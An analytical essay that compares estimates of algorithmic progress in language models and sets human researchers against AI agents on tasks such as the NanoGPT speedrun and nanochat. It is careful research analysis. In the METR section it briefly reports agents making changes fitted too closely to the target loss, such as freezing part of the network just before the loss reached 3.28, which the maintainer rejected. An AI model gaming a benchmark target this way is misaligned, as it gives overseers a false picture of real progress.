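The figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. The largest models had 29 million parameters and used only about 2·10¹⁷ FLOP, so reaching 1.3·10²² FLOP means extending the curves by nearly five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes accounted for most of the total throughout, so the evidence for their dominance is stronger than the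 evidence for the total itself.

The test conditions could also have favoured either architecture. Every passage was 128 tokens long, so the Transformer could benefit little from long-range connections. But the LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens at a time, and far fewer researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might narrow the gap.

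### Rising compute and the choice of reference model

If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, measured progress can continue for years without new ideas. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, trained with steadily more compute, would gain about 63% a year over an LSTM even if neither design changed. Compared with Transformers without mixture of experts, the same series would show a constant twofold gain.

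Both calculations are correct. The first measures how fast an old design falls behind, and the second measures how much better the newer models are than the obvious alternative. A trend measured against the LSTM is of very little use to a developer who wants to know whether next year's methods will beat this year's.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a deliberately extreme example to show how growth in compute can be mistaken for better methods. Researchers commonly assume that capability equals A·T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods, so they attribute whatever compute doesn't explain to better methods. Suppose instead that capability is min(A, T)·T, so that good methods help only if there is enough compute to use them. When the methods are ahead of the compute, capability equals T². The usual calculation then gives A = T, so doubling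 the compute appears to double the quality of the methods. If compute stopped growing, the apparent progress in methods would stop too.

Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and that better data explains this more easily than scale does. It also notes that the effect of scale might change outside the small range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

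Comparisons between human-led research and automated search should hold compute fixed. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at around 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain since 2012 could be only about 20-fold. That is about 1.3 times a year over eleven years, less than half the rate that Ho and colleagues found. The lower rate is the more relevant comparison for a search that tests small models, although people chose many of these improvements for how they worked in larger models.

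### Newer estimates

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 cover more recent models and mostly use benchmark scores instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is the sigmoid function. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit can compare models that never took the same one.

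The effect of compute alone on capability was estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained by the same recipe. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. At a fixed amount of compute, leading models improved by 0.297 a year. A year of improvement therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

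That figure rests on three lines, each fitted to four models. The Llama 2 family gives a 4-fold gain per year, and Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain. Including statistical error, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to discard it. They also had too little data to test whether the gain depends on scale, so they assumed it does not.

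Unlike the others, the highest estimate measures "catch-up" progress, or how quickly others can reproduce a capability with less compute once somebody has achieved it. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. The analysis groups models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks and tracks the smallest training run that reached each level. The compute required fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median level, and by a factor of about 60 a year on a weighted average.

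Individual levels range from 2 times a year to about 30,000 times, and the line for the most extreme level covers only seven months. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two unusually inefficient models drove the results. Rerunning the analysis without them lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16, and the commenter withdrew that objection. The median therefore seems more reliable than the weighted average. MIRI's forecast for the following year was 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

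Catching up is easier than leading. A newcomer can train a small model on text written by a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the compute used for the larger model is not counted. Later developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, need less training compute because they use more compute on each answer. The catch-up rate helps predict how fast a capability will spread, but it would be the wrong standard for judging a search for something nobody has yet found.

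The lowest of the new estimates comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026). Patel and Han trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using combinations of public model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Going from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year.

| Estimate | Period | How performance is measured | Gain per year |
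|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss, extrapolated from small models | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Models up to 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6 |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Benchmark index, catch-up only | 16 to 60 |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Ten benchmarks, small models | 1.57 |

Some of the spread in these estimates is statistical noise, but they are, as expected, lowest where researchers trained small models under controlled conditions and highest where the data include distilled models and techniques applied after training. Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of a tenfold improvement a year for everything combined, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times, and warns that this estimate could change from one day to the next.

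*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the eight-month halving time, which comes from a fit to loss and equals about 2.8 times a year, alongside two other estimates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 times a year, and an estimate based on falling prices gives about 3 times a year. The three figures are close, but their agreement can mislead because they do not measure the same quantity.

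### How much of the progress is architecture

Patel and Han's experiment most directly separates the effect of better data from that of other improvements. Over the six years, better data contributed a factor of 12.0 (1.51 a year) and better model recipes a factor of 3.7 (1.24 a year). The recipes ranged from that of GPT-2 to that of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published their methods in detail. They include optimisers, learning-rate schedules and starting weights as well as architecture, so at this scale architecture alone probably contributed a factor of less than 1.24 a year.

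The separate gains, 12.0 from data and 3.7 from recipes, again multiply to more than the combined gain. Their product is 44, but 1.57 times a year for six years is about 15. Patel and Han conclude that data and recipes contribute mostly independently, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. In terms of compute, however, each improvement helps less than its separate figure suggests when the other is already in place.

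The experiment also puts architecture at a disadvantage. Much architectural work keeps training stable in very large models, handles long texts or makes a finished model cheaper to run, and none of these benefits show up in short runs of small models. Better data, however, may help small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for poor text. Patel and Han suggest that model improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable.

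In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, architecture accounts for by far the largest share of the gains, with the Transformer alone at 72%. This can be reconciled with Patel and Han's result, because their comparison begins in 2019, when the Transformer was already standard, and so leaves out the largest architectural change. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed collection of web text and excluded data improvements from their total, so their result can't show how much those improvements contributed. For the years since 2019, the evidence suggests that data contributed more than architecture to gains in small models.

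Beren Millidge argues for the importance of data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), but he also sees signs that other methods have begun to contribute more. He points to new architectures from DeepSeek and Google, and to Muon, an optimiser that was starting to replace AdamW.

Techniques applied after training add further gains that have little to do with architecture. According to Epoch AI's review, Davidson and colleagues found that individual techniques usually improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10-fold for the move to reasoning models, which also cost more to run. Nobody has a reliable yearly rate of improvement from these techniques, because companies publish little about how much compute they spend on them.

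### A few jumps among many small steps

An exponential fitted to almost any history of research would be a smooth curve, so it cannot show whether the pace of human research changed. Ho and colleagues tested for a change by allowing different rates before and after a given year. The rates differed markedly only when they split the data at the start of 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced. Splitting it at 2018 gave no sign of a slowdown afterwards. They took this as evidence against the idea that the Transformer was a single great advance followed by lesser ones, though they had too little data to detect modest changes.

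The scaling experiments suggest another explanation for the missing slowdown. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 scale and, combined with the rebalancing of parameters and data, about 1,300-fold at 2023 scale. One design change could therefore have produced several years of apparently steady progress as compute budgets grew. I find this explanation the more convincing of the two. It implies that people made one large jump in architecture and many small improvements, similar to those in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

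Automated search seems able to match the small improvements that human researchers make. Primer needed 1.1 to 1.5 times less compute than Transformer++ in most tests. At the human-led rate of 1.24 times a year, that saving equals about six months to two years of work on model recipes. The comparison is rough because the tests differ and neither figure includes the compute used to develop each innovation.

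The jump from the LSTM to the Transformer is harder for automated search to match. Even at the smallest scale Gundlach and colleagues compared, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, and a factor of about 6 came from the early Transformer. No search described so far has found a design with an advantage that large over the best human alternative, let alone one whose advantage keeps growing with compute.

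It is also impossible to say how often people make such jumps, because the record from 2012 to 2023 contains only one. If jumps occur at random at a constant average rate, one in eleven years is statistically compatible with anything from one every two years to one every 400 years.

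## Automated systems and human researchers on the same tasks

Comparing a single search with the field's overall rate of progress gives only a rough measure. The comparison is more direct when people and agents have worked on the same code with the same goal. Most of these tasks involve training a small language model as quickly as possible, and gains can come from the architecture, the optimiser or more efficient code.

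### What a fair comparison holds fixed

For a fair comparison, automated systems and human researchers should start from the same code, because improving a poorly tuned program is much easier than improving a good one. They need the same hardware, since a change that saves time on one chip may save none on another. The evaluation should also be the same, including the number of repeat runs needed to support a claim. Both should have the same access to published ideas, because an agent that can look up the winning code, or whose language model was trained on it, may only be copying.

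Even on the same task, whether agents or people do better can depend on whether progress is measured against time, experiments, computation or money. Agents work day and night and can run many experiments at once, which favours them per calendar day. People tend to run fewer experiments and choose them more carefully, so they benefit from comparisons per experiment or per GPU-hour. Comparing total cost accounts for both labour and computation, but requires setting a price on human time.

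### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the best public record of human progress on a task of this kind. Jordan's *modded-nanogpt* defines the goal as reaching a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight H100 GPUs. The models have about 124 million parameters. Anyone can submit code that beats the current time, and may change the architecture, optimiser, hyperparameters and low-level GPU code.

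| Date | Training time | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting code |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | First improvement |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | Around the 19th record |
| March 2026 | 85.6 seconds | 78th record |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | New attention gate, by a student team at Yale |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds | Agent system from the company Recursive |

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, classified the first 77 speedrun records by where their ideas came from. Together, the records made training 31 times faster. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records, the Muon optimiser, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Much of the rapid early progress therefore came from applying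 existing research.

According to METR, architectural changes dominated the early records, attention and parallel computation became more important in the middle, and optimisers and GPU code became more important later. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by individual changes in 2025, which total 28 seconds. New modules, new gates and a dropped layer account for 6.5 seconds, or 23%. Including changes to the length of the attention window raises this to 38%. The rest came from data handling, batch sizes, numerical precision, the optimiser and faster code.

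People were still finding architectural improvements in 2026. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how the Yale team set its record by adding an adjustable gate to each attention head in most layers. The network then needed 30 fewer training steps, which saved 0.6 seconds. The team had first tried dozens of ideas that failed, mostly involving optimisers, activation functions and schedules.

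Four of the first 77 records list an AI agent alongside a human contributor. Hiverge improved distributed training and the gates on skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers. Locus and Aster improved GPU code. Station changed the training schedule and found that the compiled code had not been applying one setting for months. Only Hiverge's record includes an architectural change. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but found them similar to a random sample of recent human records.

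Wang (2026) reports that Recursive's system set the June record by reducing the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, or by 3%. The average record since January 2025 saved about 1.3%. CLS (2026), in *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system*, reports that the same system also achieved the best results on two other benchmarks without being adapted to each task. These are the company's own preliminary claims, and comparing the system's efficiency with people's would also require knowing how much compute it used.

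### One agent run, several denominators

In July, METR (2026) compared the cost of human and agent progress on the speedrun. It interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model estimate the work behind each record. Since January 2025, reducing the training time by 1% had taken people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This estimate leaves out work by the researchers whose papers inspired some of the records.

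METR then ran six language models as agents, starting from the 78th record. Each had 32 H100 GPUs and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reduced the training time by about 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the code.

The table compares the Opus 4.8 run with what human contributors would need to achieve the same 1.5%. The human time and GPU cost are calculated from the average pace of the records and the two contributors' spending.

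| Measure | Claude Opus 4.8 | Human contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | up to 5 days | about 8 days |
| GPU cost | about $7,000 to $9,000 | about $300 |
| Total cost | up to $10,000 | about $4,000 |

The agent took less calendar time than the human researchers but cost more. People probably also gained more per experiment, since the Yale team tried dozens of ideas for a 0.7% gain, while GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants for 1%. The calendar comparison is a little unfair to people, because the contributors chose their own hours and a laboratory could have put more staff on the task. The cost comparison may be unfair to the agents, because METR thinks its setup encouraged wasteful experiments, although it doubts that a cheaper setup would have increased the largest speedup they reached.

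METR summarises each agent's performance with an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better investment only below that budget. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, but it depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 is $120, and if it costs them $10,000, the horizon is $14,400.

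The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted agent changes worth only about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of the one from GPT-5.5. He rejected some changes that were fitted too closely to the target loss of 3.28, such as freezing part of the network just before the loss reached it. Most of the agents' changes adjusted the training schedule or other settings. The closest to an architectural change was a narrower attention window in the last stage of training, which saved about 0.6%.

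### From reproducing records to setting them

A year earlier, agents had trouble even repeating what people had done. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), by researchers at Meta, turned the speedrun's history into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent gets the code for one record and must reproduce the next improvement, either without hints or with hints that range from pseudocode to a description like one in a research paper. Models such as o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet struggled even with detailed hints. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the result is mainly useful as a historical baseline.

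The largest agent experiments of 2026 used a different version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of time. The architecture and data are fixed, and contestants may change only the optimiser, the schedules, the starting weights and some hyperparameters. The results therefore aren't evidence about architecture discovery, and they don't show that training got faster, since each step may take longer. ASI-Arch is still the closest comparison for architecture. Its best design gained more over DeltaNet than Mamba2 did, but the runs weren't repeated.

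Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks in the spring, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. The reference code needed 3,500 training steps, and Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment* gives the best public record at the start as 3,225. The Claude agent reached 2,930 steps, by which time the human record had fallen to 2,990.

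Humans contributed to that record. The agents could read other contestants' public submissions, and the Claude agent's final recipe relied on Contra-Muon, an optimiser another contestant had published. Staff at Prime Intellect also intervened about 100 times, often just to check on progress but sometimes to redirect or restart an agent. When the company required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

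In August, Prime Intellect removed internet access and tested 18 models in 153 runs, each on eight H200 GPUs. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gives a starting point of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600 steps. The table shows some of the best runs.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
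| Kimi K3 with Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days |

No agent matched the human record, though Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap. The evaluation was somewhat stricter for the agents. The public leaderboard accepted the starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but the same recipe needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's test.

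The agents compare better on calendar time. People took roughly three months to go from 3,225 steps to 2,600, while Fable 5 went from 3,290 to 2,726 in less than nine days. But the models may have learned relevant ideas in training, and Prime Intellect found that every successful ingredient resembled something in the literature. The human contestants could also build on the agents' records from May.

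GPT-5.5 did worse in August, when it needed 3,234 steps, than in the spring, when it needed 2,950. In the spring it had far more computation, as well as human help, results from the Claude agent and access to other people's latest ideas. The two experiments can't separate these causes, but a model's score clearly depends on the conditions and isn't a fixed measure of its research ability.

The software around the model seems to have mattered less. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a language model a persistent Python session, saved notes and the ability to start subagents. With it, Kimi K3 worked on the speedrun for 85.5 hours and produced 19 validated records, meaning improvements on its own previous best. The best was 2,930 steps, compared with 2,974 for the same model using its developer's software. Repeat runs of the same model and software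 differ by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so the difference could easily be chance. Karten and colleagues also conclude that the choice of software had little effect on the final records.

In NanoGPT-Bench, which Prime Intellect cites, agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days. That share is small, but the agents had only 1.8% of the time. An agent that recovered 5% would have progressed more than twice as fast per day as the human contributors.

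### Autoresearch on nanochat

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat is an open project for training small language models. Its leaderboard tracks how long it takes to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, an average score across 22 tests. In January 2026, training took 3.04 hours and cost about $73 on eight H100 GPUs, according to a post by Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes. Karpathy credited many of the latest improvements to the NanoGPT speedrun. By early March, the time had fallen to about two hours.

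That month, Karpathy released autoresearch, a single-GPU version of nanochat's training code that an agent can edit. According to his announcement, reproduced in Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, a person improves the written instructions and the agent improves about 630 lines of code. The agent makes a change, trains a model for five minutes and keeps the change if the score improves. It then repeats the process, and can run about 12 experiments an hour.

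Karpathy had also used agents on nanochat itself. In *Karpathy's Autoresearch*, Bansal (2026) relays Karpathy's report of 110 code changes in 12 hours, which improved validation loss without slowing training. In a run of about 48 hours, the agent found about 20 changes to a 12-layer model that lowered the loss. According to VibeCodeHQ, the gains were additive and carried over to 24-layer models.

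The transfer to the deeper model is the most valuable part of this result. The nanochat leaderboard accepts a change only if it is likely to work at different depths, and a search on one small model could easily have found tricks that work only on that model. Still, a 24-layer model is small. The 20 changes may not all be architectural discoveries, because the agent could also alter the batch size and other settings.

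A later study shows more clearly how much of this work is architectural. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran groups of agents on three tasks without human intervention during the search. Different agents specialised in architecture, optimisation and other parts of the training recipe.

| Task | Starting code | Improvement | Trials | Architecture trials |
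|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf, a contest to train a tiny language model | Leading public entry | 0.81% fewer bits per byte | 900 | 95 |
| nanochat with 12 layers | Unmodified public code | 38.7% higher CORE score | 200 | 42 |
| Fast training on CIFAR-10 | Unmodified public code | 4.6% less time | 97 | 20 |

About 13% of all trials were architectural. This count includes failed trials, but it is conservative because other specialists sometimes rewrote parts of the network too. In the nanochat run, one important change made attention run faster on the GPU, and the agents improved the score by using the time saved to train on more text. Ning and colleagues found that the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as structurally new as the Transformer had been.

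The gain on Parameter Golf was small partly because the agents started from a strong entry. The contest's original baseline scored 1.2244 bits per byte, and public entries had already reduced this by 12%, to 1.0810. The agents brought it down to 1.0722. The 38.7% gain on nanochat can't be compared directly with these figures, because CORE is a different measure and can be noisy.

### Faster code, published results and open questions

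Anthropic reports a much larger gain on a task in which a model must speed up training code. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's models made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. The task measures code speed, not architecture, and Anthropic tested its own models.

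The comparison with people, 52 against 4, is also less clear than it appears, because the human figure is the time needed to reach a particular speedup, not the best a person could do with more time. The starting code must also have been very inefficient to allow a 52-fold improvement. On the speedrun, where people had spent nearly two years removing inefficiencies, the best agent in METR's test gained 1.5%.

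Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the agent AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning research tasks, and it beat the best published result on six. An agent can therefore match published work on several kinds of problem. The comparison doesn't show that the agent is more efficient, because the researchers behind the published results had different budgets and tools. The tasks also cover machine learning broadly, so the six successes can't be counted as six better architectures.

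In every task so far, agents could measure their progress with a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) instead gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach. But the outcome suggests that skill at improving a score doesn't guarantee good judgment about what to test or what the results mean.

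### Two days of agent work and two days of human progress

It is tempting to compare a short agent run with the yearly rate of progress in the field. If methods improve by a factor of 2.8 each year, as the often quoted estimate has it, the gain in two days is

2.8^(2/365) ≈ 1.006

or about 0.6%. In Prime Intellect's August test, Claude Sonnet 5 reduced the number of training steps from 3,290 to 3,105 in two days. If each step costs the same, that is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.06, or 6%. The agent appears to have worked ten times as fast as the entire field, with only eight GPUs. If it could repeat this every two days for a year, the total gain would be about 39,000-fold.

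Nothing like that will happen, mainly because the agent started well behind the best known recipe. Human contestants had already reached 2,600 steps, so the agent had plenty left to find. People also work quickly under these conditions, as the table shows.

| Human progress | Gain per year | Gain in two days |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 | 0.6% |
| Training a GPT-2-sized model since 2019 | 1.6 to 1.7 | 0.3% |
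| NanoGPT speedrun since January 2025 | about 2 | 0.4% |
| First nine days of the NanoGPT speedrun | — | 8% |

The second row uses two estimates that METR cites. The last row is based on a single improvement, from 45 minutes to 31.4, which is too little to predict a year of progress from, but it is the closest match to the agent's situation. When agents started from the 78th speedrun record instead, the apparent tenfold advantage disappeared: the best agent gained 1.5% in five days, compared with 1.4% at the field's average rate.

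The agent's progress also slowed by more than 85% after the first day. Fable 5 saved 280 steps that day and 284 over the next 7.7 days. Running more agents from the same starting point wouldn't fully make up for this, because Prime Intellect found that different models mostly discover the same ideas. The published figures also somewhat overstate typical performance, since the company usually started at least three runs and continued only the most promising.

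The model's small size is another problem. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* points out that the speedrun misses effects that depend on scale, which probably account for most of the human progress since 2012. A small-scale gain can carry over, as Muon did when the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it for much larger models. But a 6% saving at 124 million parameters could just as well disappear in a model a thousand times larger.

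The comparison disadvantages the agent in one respect, because the field's rate of progress includes gains from better training data, while the speedrun keeps the data fixed. An agent free to choose its data might find more improvements, but it would then be even harder to tell how much of the gain came from architecture.

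## How small test models, noise and selection limit what a search can find

A search can try thousands of designs only if each test takes little compute. Most searches therefore use proxy runs, small training runs meant to predict how a design will perform at full size. They usually train each candidate once and choose the winners by an automatic score. A winner chosen this way may not be an improvement, because rankings can change with model size, single runs are noisy, and designs can score well for the wrong reasons.

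### When loss curves cross

Suppose two designs follow the training scaling law with the same irreducible loss:

Design X: L = 1.9 + 50·C^(−0.08)

Design Y: L = 1.9 + 80·C^(−0.09)

In a proxy run of 10¹⁷ FLOP, X reaches a loss of 4.08 and Y reaches 4.26. Y would need 2.4 times as much compute to match X, so any sensible search would keep X and drop Y. But Y has the larger exponent, so its reducible loss falls faster. The curves meet where 50·C^(−0.08) equals 80·C^(−0.09), which gives

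C = (80/50)^(1/(0.09 − 0.08)) = 1.6¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.6·10²⁰ FLOP

Beyond that point, Y has the lower loss. At 10²³ FLOP, Y's loss is 2.58 and X's is 2.62, and Y can reach X's loss with about half the compute. The search chose the wrong design for a large model even though it measured both small models without error.

Running each design at several sizes would reveal the different slopes, but predicting where the curves cross is much harder. If the losses at 10¹⁷ FLOP stay the same but the exponents differ by 0.005 instead of 0.01, the crossing moves from 2.6·10²⁰ to about 6.7·10²³ FLOP. Very few small-scale experiments can measure an exponent that precisely.

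The LSTM and the Transformer also have different exponents, 0.067 and 0.093 in the fits by Gundlach and colleagues. The curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, far below any useful proxy run. A small search that happened to try a modern Transformer would therefore have ranked it above the LSTM, but would have understated the gain. The fits imply a gain of about 14-fold over an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP, but more than 600-fold over one trained with 10²³.

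A similar change could easily have performed worse at small scale. If the Transformer's coefficient A had been 50% larger, with the same exponent, it would have done worse than the LSTM in every run below about 5·10¹⁹ FLOP, which is several hundred times the compute of one of ASI-Arch's small tests. New architectures often start at a disadvantage because people have spent years adapting the optimiser, normalisation and schedule to the old one. If a search dropped every architecture that did worse in small tests, its results would never show which of them had the better exponent.

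### Architectures that changed places

The best-known evidence on this point is from *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), in which Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, using the same text and number of steps. One was the Evolved Transformer, which an evolutionary search had found. Another, the GLU-Transformer, adds a human-designed gate to the feed-forward block. The table gives their losses on held-out text.

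| Size (parameters of the standard model) | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | GLU-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16M) | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.35 |
| Small (60M) | 2.02 | 2.04 | 1.97 |
| Base (223M) | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.71 |
| Large (738M) | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| XL (2.9B) | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.49 |

The Evolved Transformer led only at the smallest size, where it had 3 million more parameters. At the largest size it was clearly behind, with fewer parameters but more computation per pass. The gate's advantage also disappeared, though part of its early lead came from extra parameters.

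Of the ten designs, the plain Transformer improved fastest with compute, though others beat it at particular sizes. Going from 224 to 739 million parameters lowered the loss of the Performer, an early linear attention design, by 0.07, half the Transformer's improvement from the same step. Agents have since concentrated on linear attention, so this result is a reason for caution, but the DeltaNet family is only distantly related to the Performer and may scale differently. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) cites earlier evidence that EfficientNet, an image model also produced by automated search, does not always scale well.

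Changes can also fail to carry over between codebases even when model size stays the same. Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 published Transformer changes in one codebase, with models of about 223 million parameters. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small changes, such as a new activation function, changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes from people who had worked in the same codebase. To check for mistakes, they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

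Poor tuning might explain the results, since every change had to use the baseline's settings. Fedus and colleagues tested this on one design, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 further configurations. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265 but stayed above the baseline's 2.182. This one test can't rule out poor tuning for the other changes, but it makes that explanation less convincing.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes at 1.2 billion parameters. On average accuracy across 12 benchmarks, six changes looked better than the baseline, six looked worse, and seven showed no clear difference. Only two improvements remained after a correction for the 19 comparisons. One of them was HybridNorm, which moves a normalisation step. At 3 billion parameters, its training broke down with all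 three random seeds.

Squared ReLU, the main discovery from the Primer search that still looks useful on its own, was among the 19. It gained 0.5 points at 1.2 billion parameters, which was not significant after the correction, and 0.9 points at 3 billion. These results are modestly encouraging for automated search and about as good as those of most of the human changes.

### Predicting the large ranking from the small one

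Zhao, Lu and colleagues finished training seven modifications at 3 billion parameters that had looked better than the baseline at 1.2 billion, and two that had clearly failed. All seven still beat the baseline and both failures still fell below it, but the order of the seven changed a lot. The modifications ranked first and sixth at 1.2 billion parameters swapped places.

The paper gives a rank correlation of −0.27 for these seven designs, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The scores in its tables give −0.43, but with so few designs neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Adding the baseline and the two failures raises the correlation to about 0.5. The small runs were good at separating bad designs from decent ones but didn't help rank the decent ones.

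The agreement on direction in all seven cases is also slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the 3-billion-parameter baseline was a single run. If that run was unlucky, all seven changes would look better than they are. Ordinary luck probably doesn't explain their leads of 0.9 to 1.7 points, but it could explain part of why those leads were larger than at the smaller size.

Other recent studies report much better agreement, mostly for changes other than architecture.

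| What varied | Small and large runs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer changes that looked helpful | 1.2B and 3B parameters | about −0.3 to −0.4 (7 designs) |
| Mixed changes to a recommendation model | Proxy and full size | 0.76 to 0.80 (14 changes) |
| Settings for reinforcement learning | 0.5B and 7B parameters | 0.90 (5 settings) |
| Training data | Small proxies and larger models | below 0.75, or above 0.92 with low learning rates |

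The second row comes from *Predictable Scaling*, in which Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues at Meta (2026) shrank recommendation models by cutting the training data and the size of the tables that represent users and items. They predicted the relative gap in loss between a changed model and the baseline, which changes more smoothly across sizes than either model's loss. Six of the 14 changes had effects larger than the difference between repeat runs, and the small models' results ranked those six correctly. The effects of the other eight were too small to tell from noise even at full size.

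The simple proxies did worse on a second recommendation model, which needed about 35 times as much computation per pass. Their errors on click predictions were about twice the noise between repeat runs. A statistical model that extrapolated each proxy's learning curve brought the errors back below the noise, and the method used 79% to 88% less compute overall. But the rank correlation, calculated from seven changes, was still only about 0.71.

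*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the source of the reinforcement learning row, shows how a good correlation can hide a consistent error. High learning rates looked promising on the small model but could make the large one overfit, and a search that favours high scores would select them.

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that small proxy models ranked training data recipes rather poorly when trained at standard learning rates, but ranked them well at much lower rates. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that models of 57 million parameters, which used 175 times less compute, usually responded to a change of dataset in the same way as models of 760 million.

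*DataDecide* (2025) tested eight methods that fit a curve through results at several small model sizes, using 25 text collections and models from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For the same compute, none chose better data than ranking the collections at one small size. This result may not hold for architectures, because ranking at a single size fails when designs have different scaling exponents.

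### The best of 1,773 equal designs

Even when all the models are the same size, picking the best of many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is, an effect called selection bias. If all 1,773 designs in a search the size of ASI-Arch's were exactly as good as the baseline, the best would still be expected to score about 3.4 standard deviations better, because the highest of 1,773 draws from a bell curve is usually about that far above the average.

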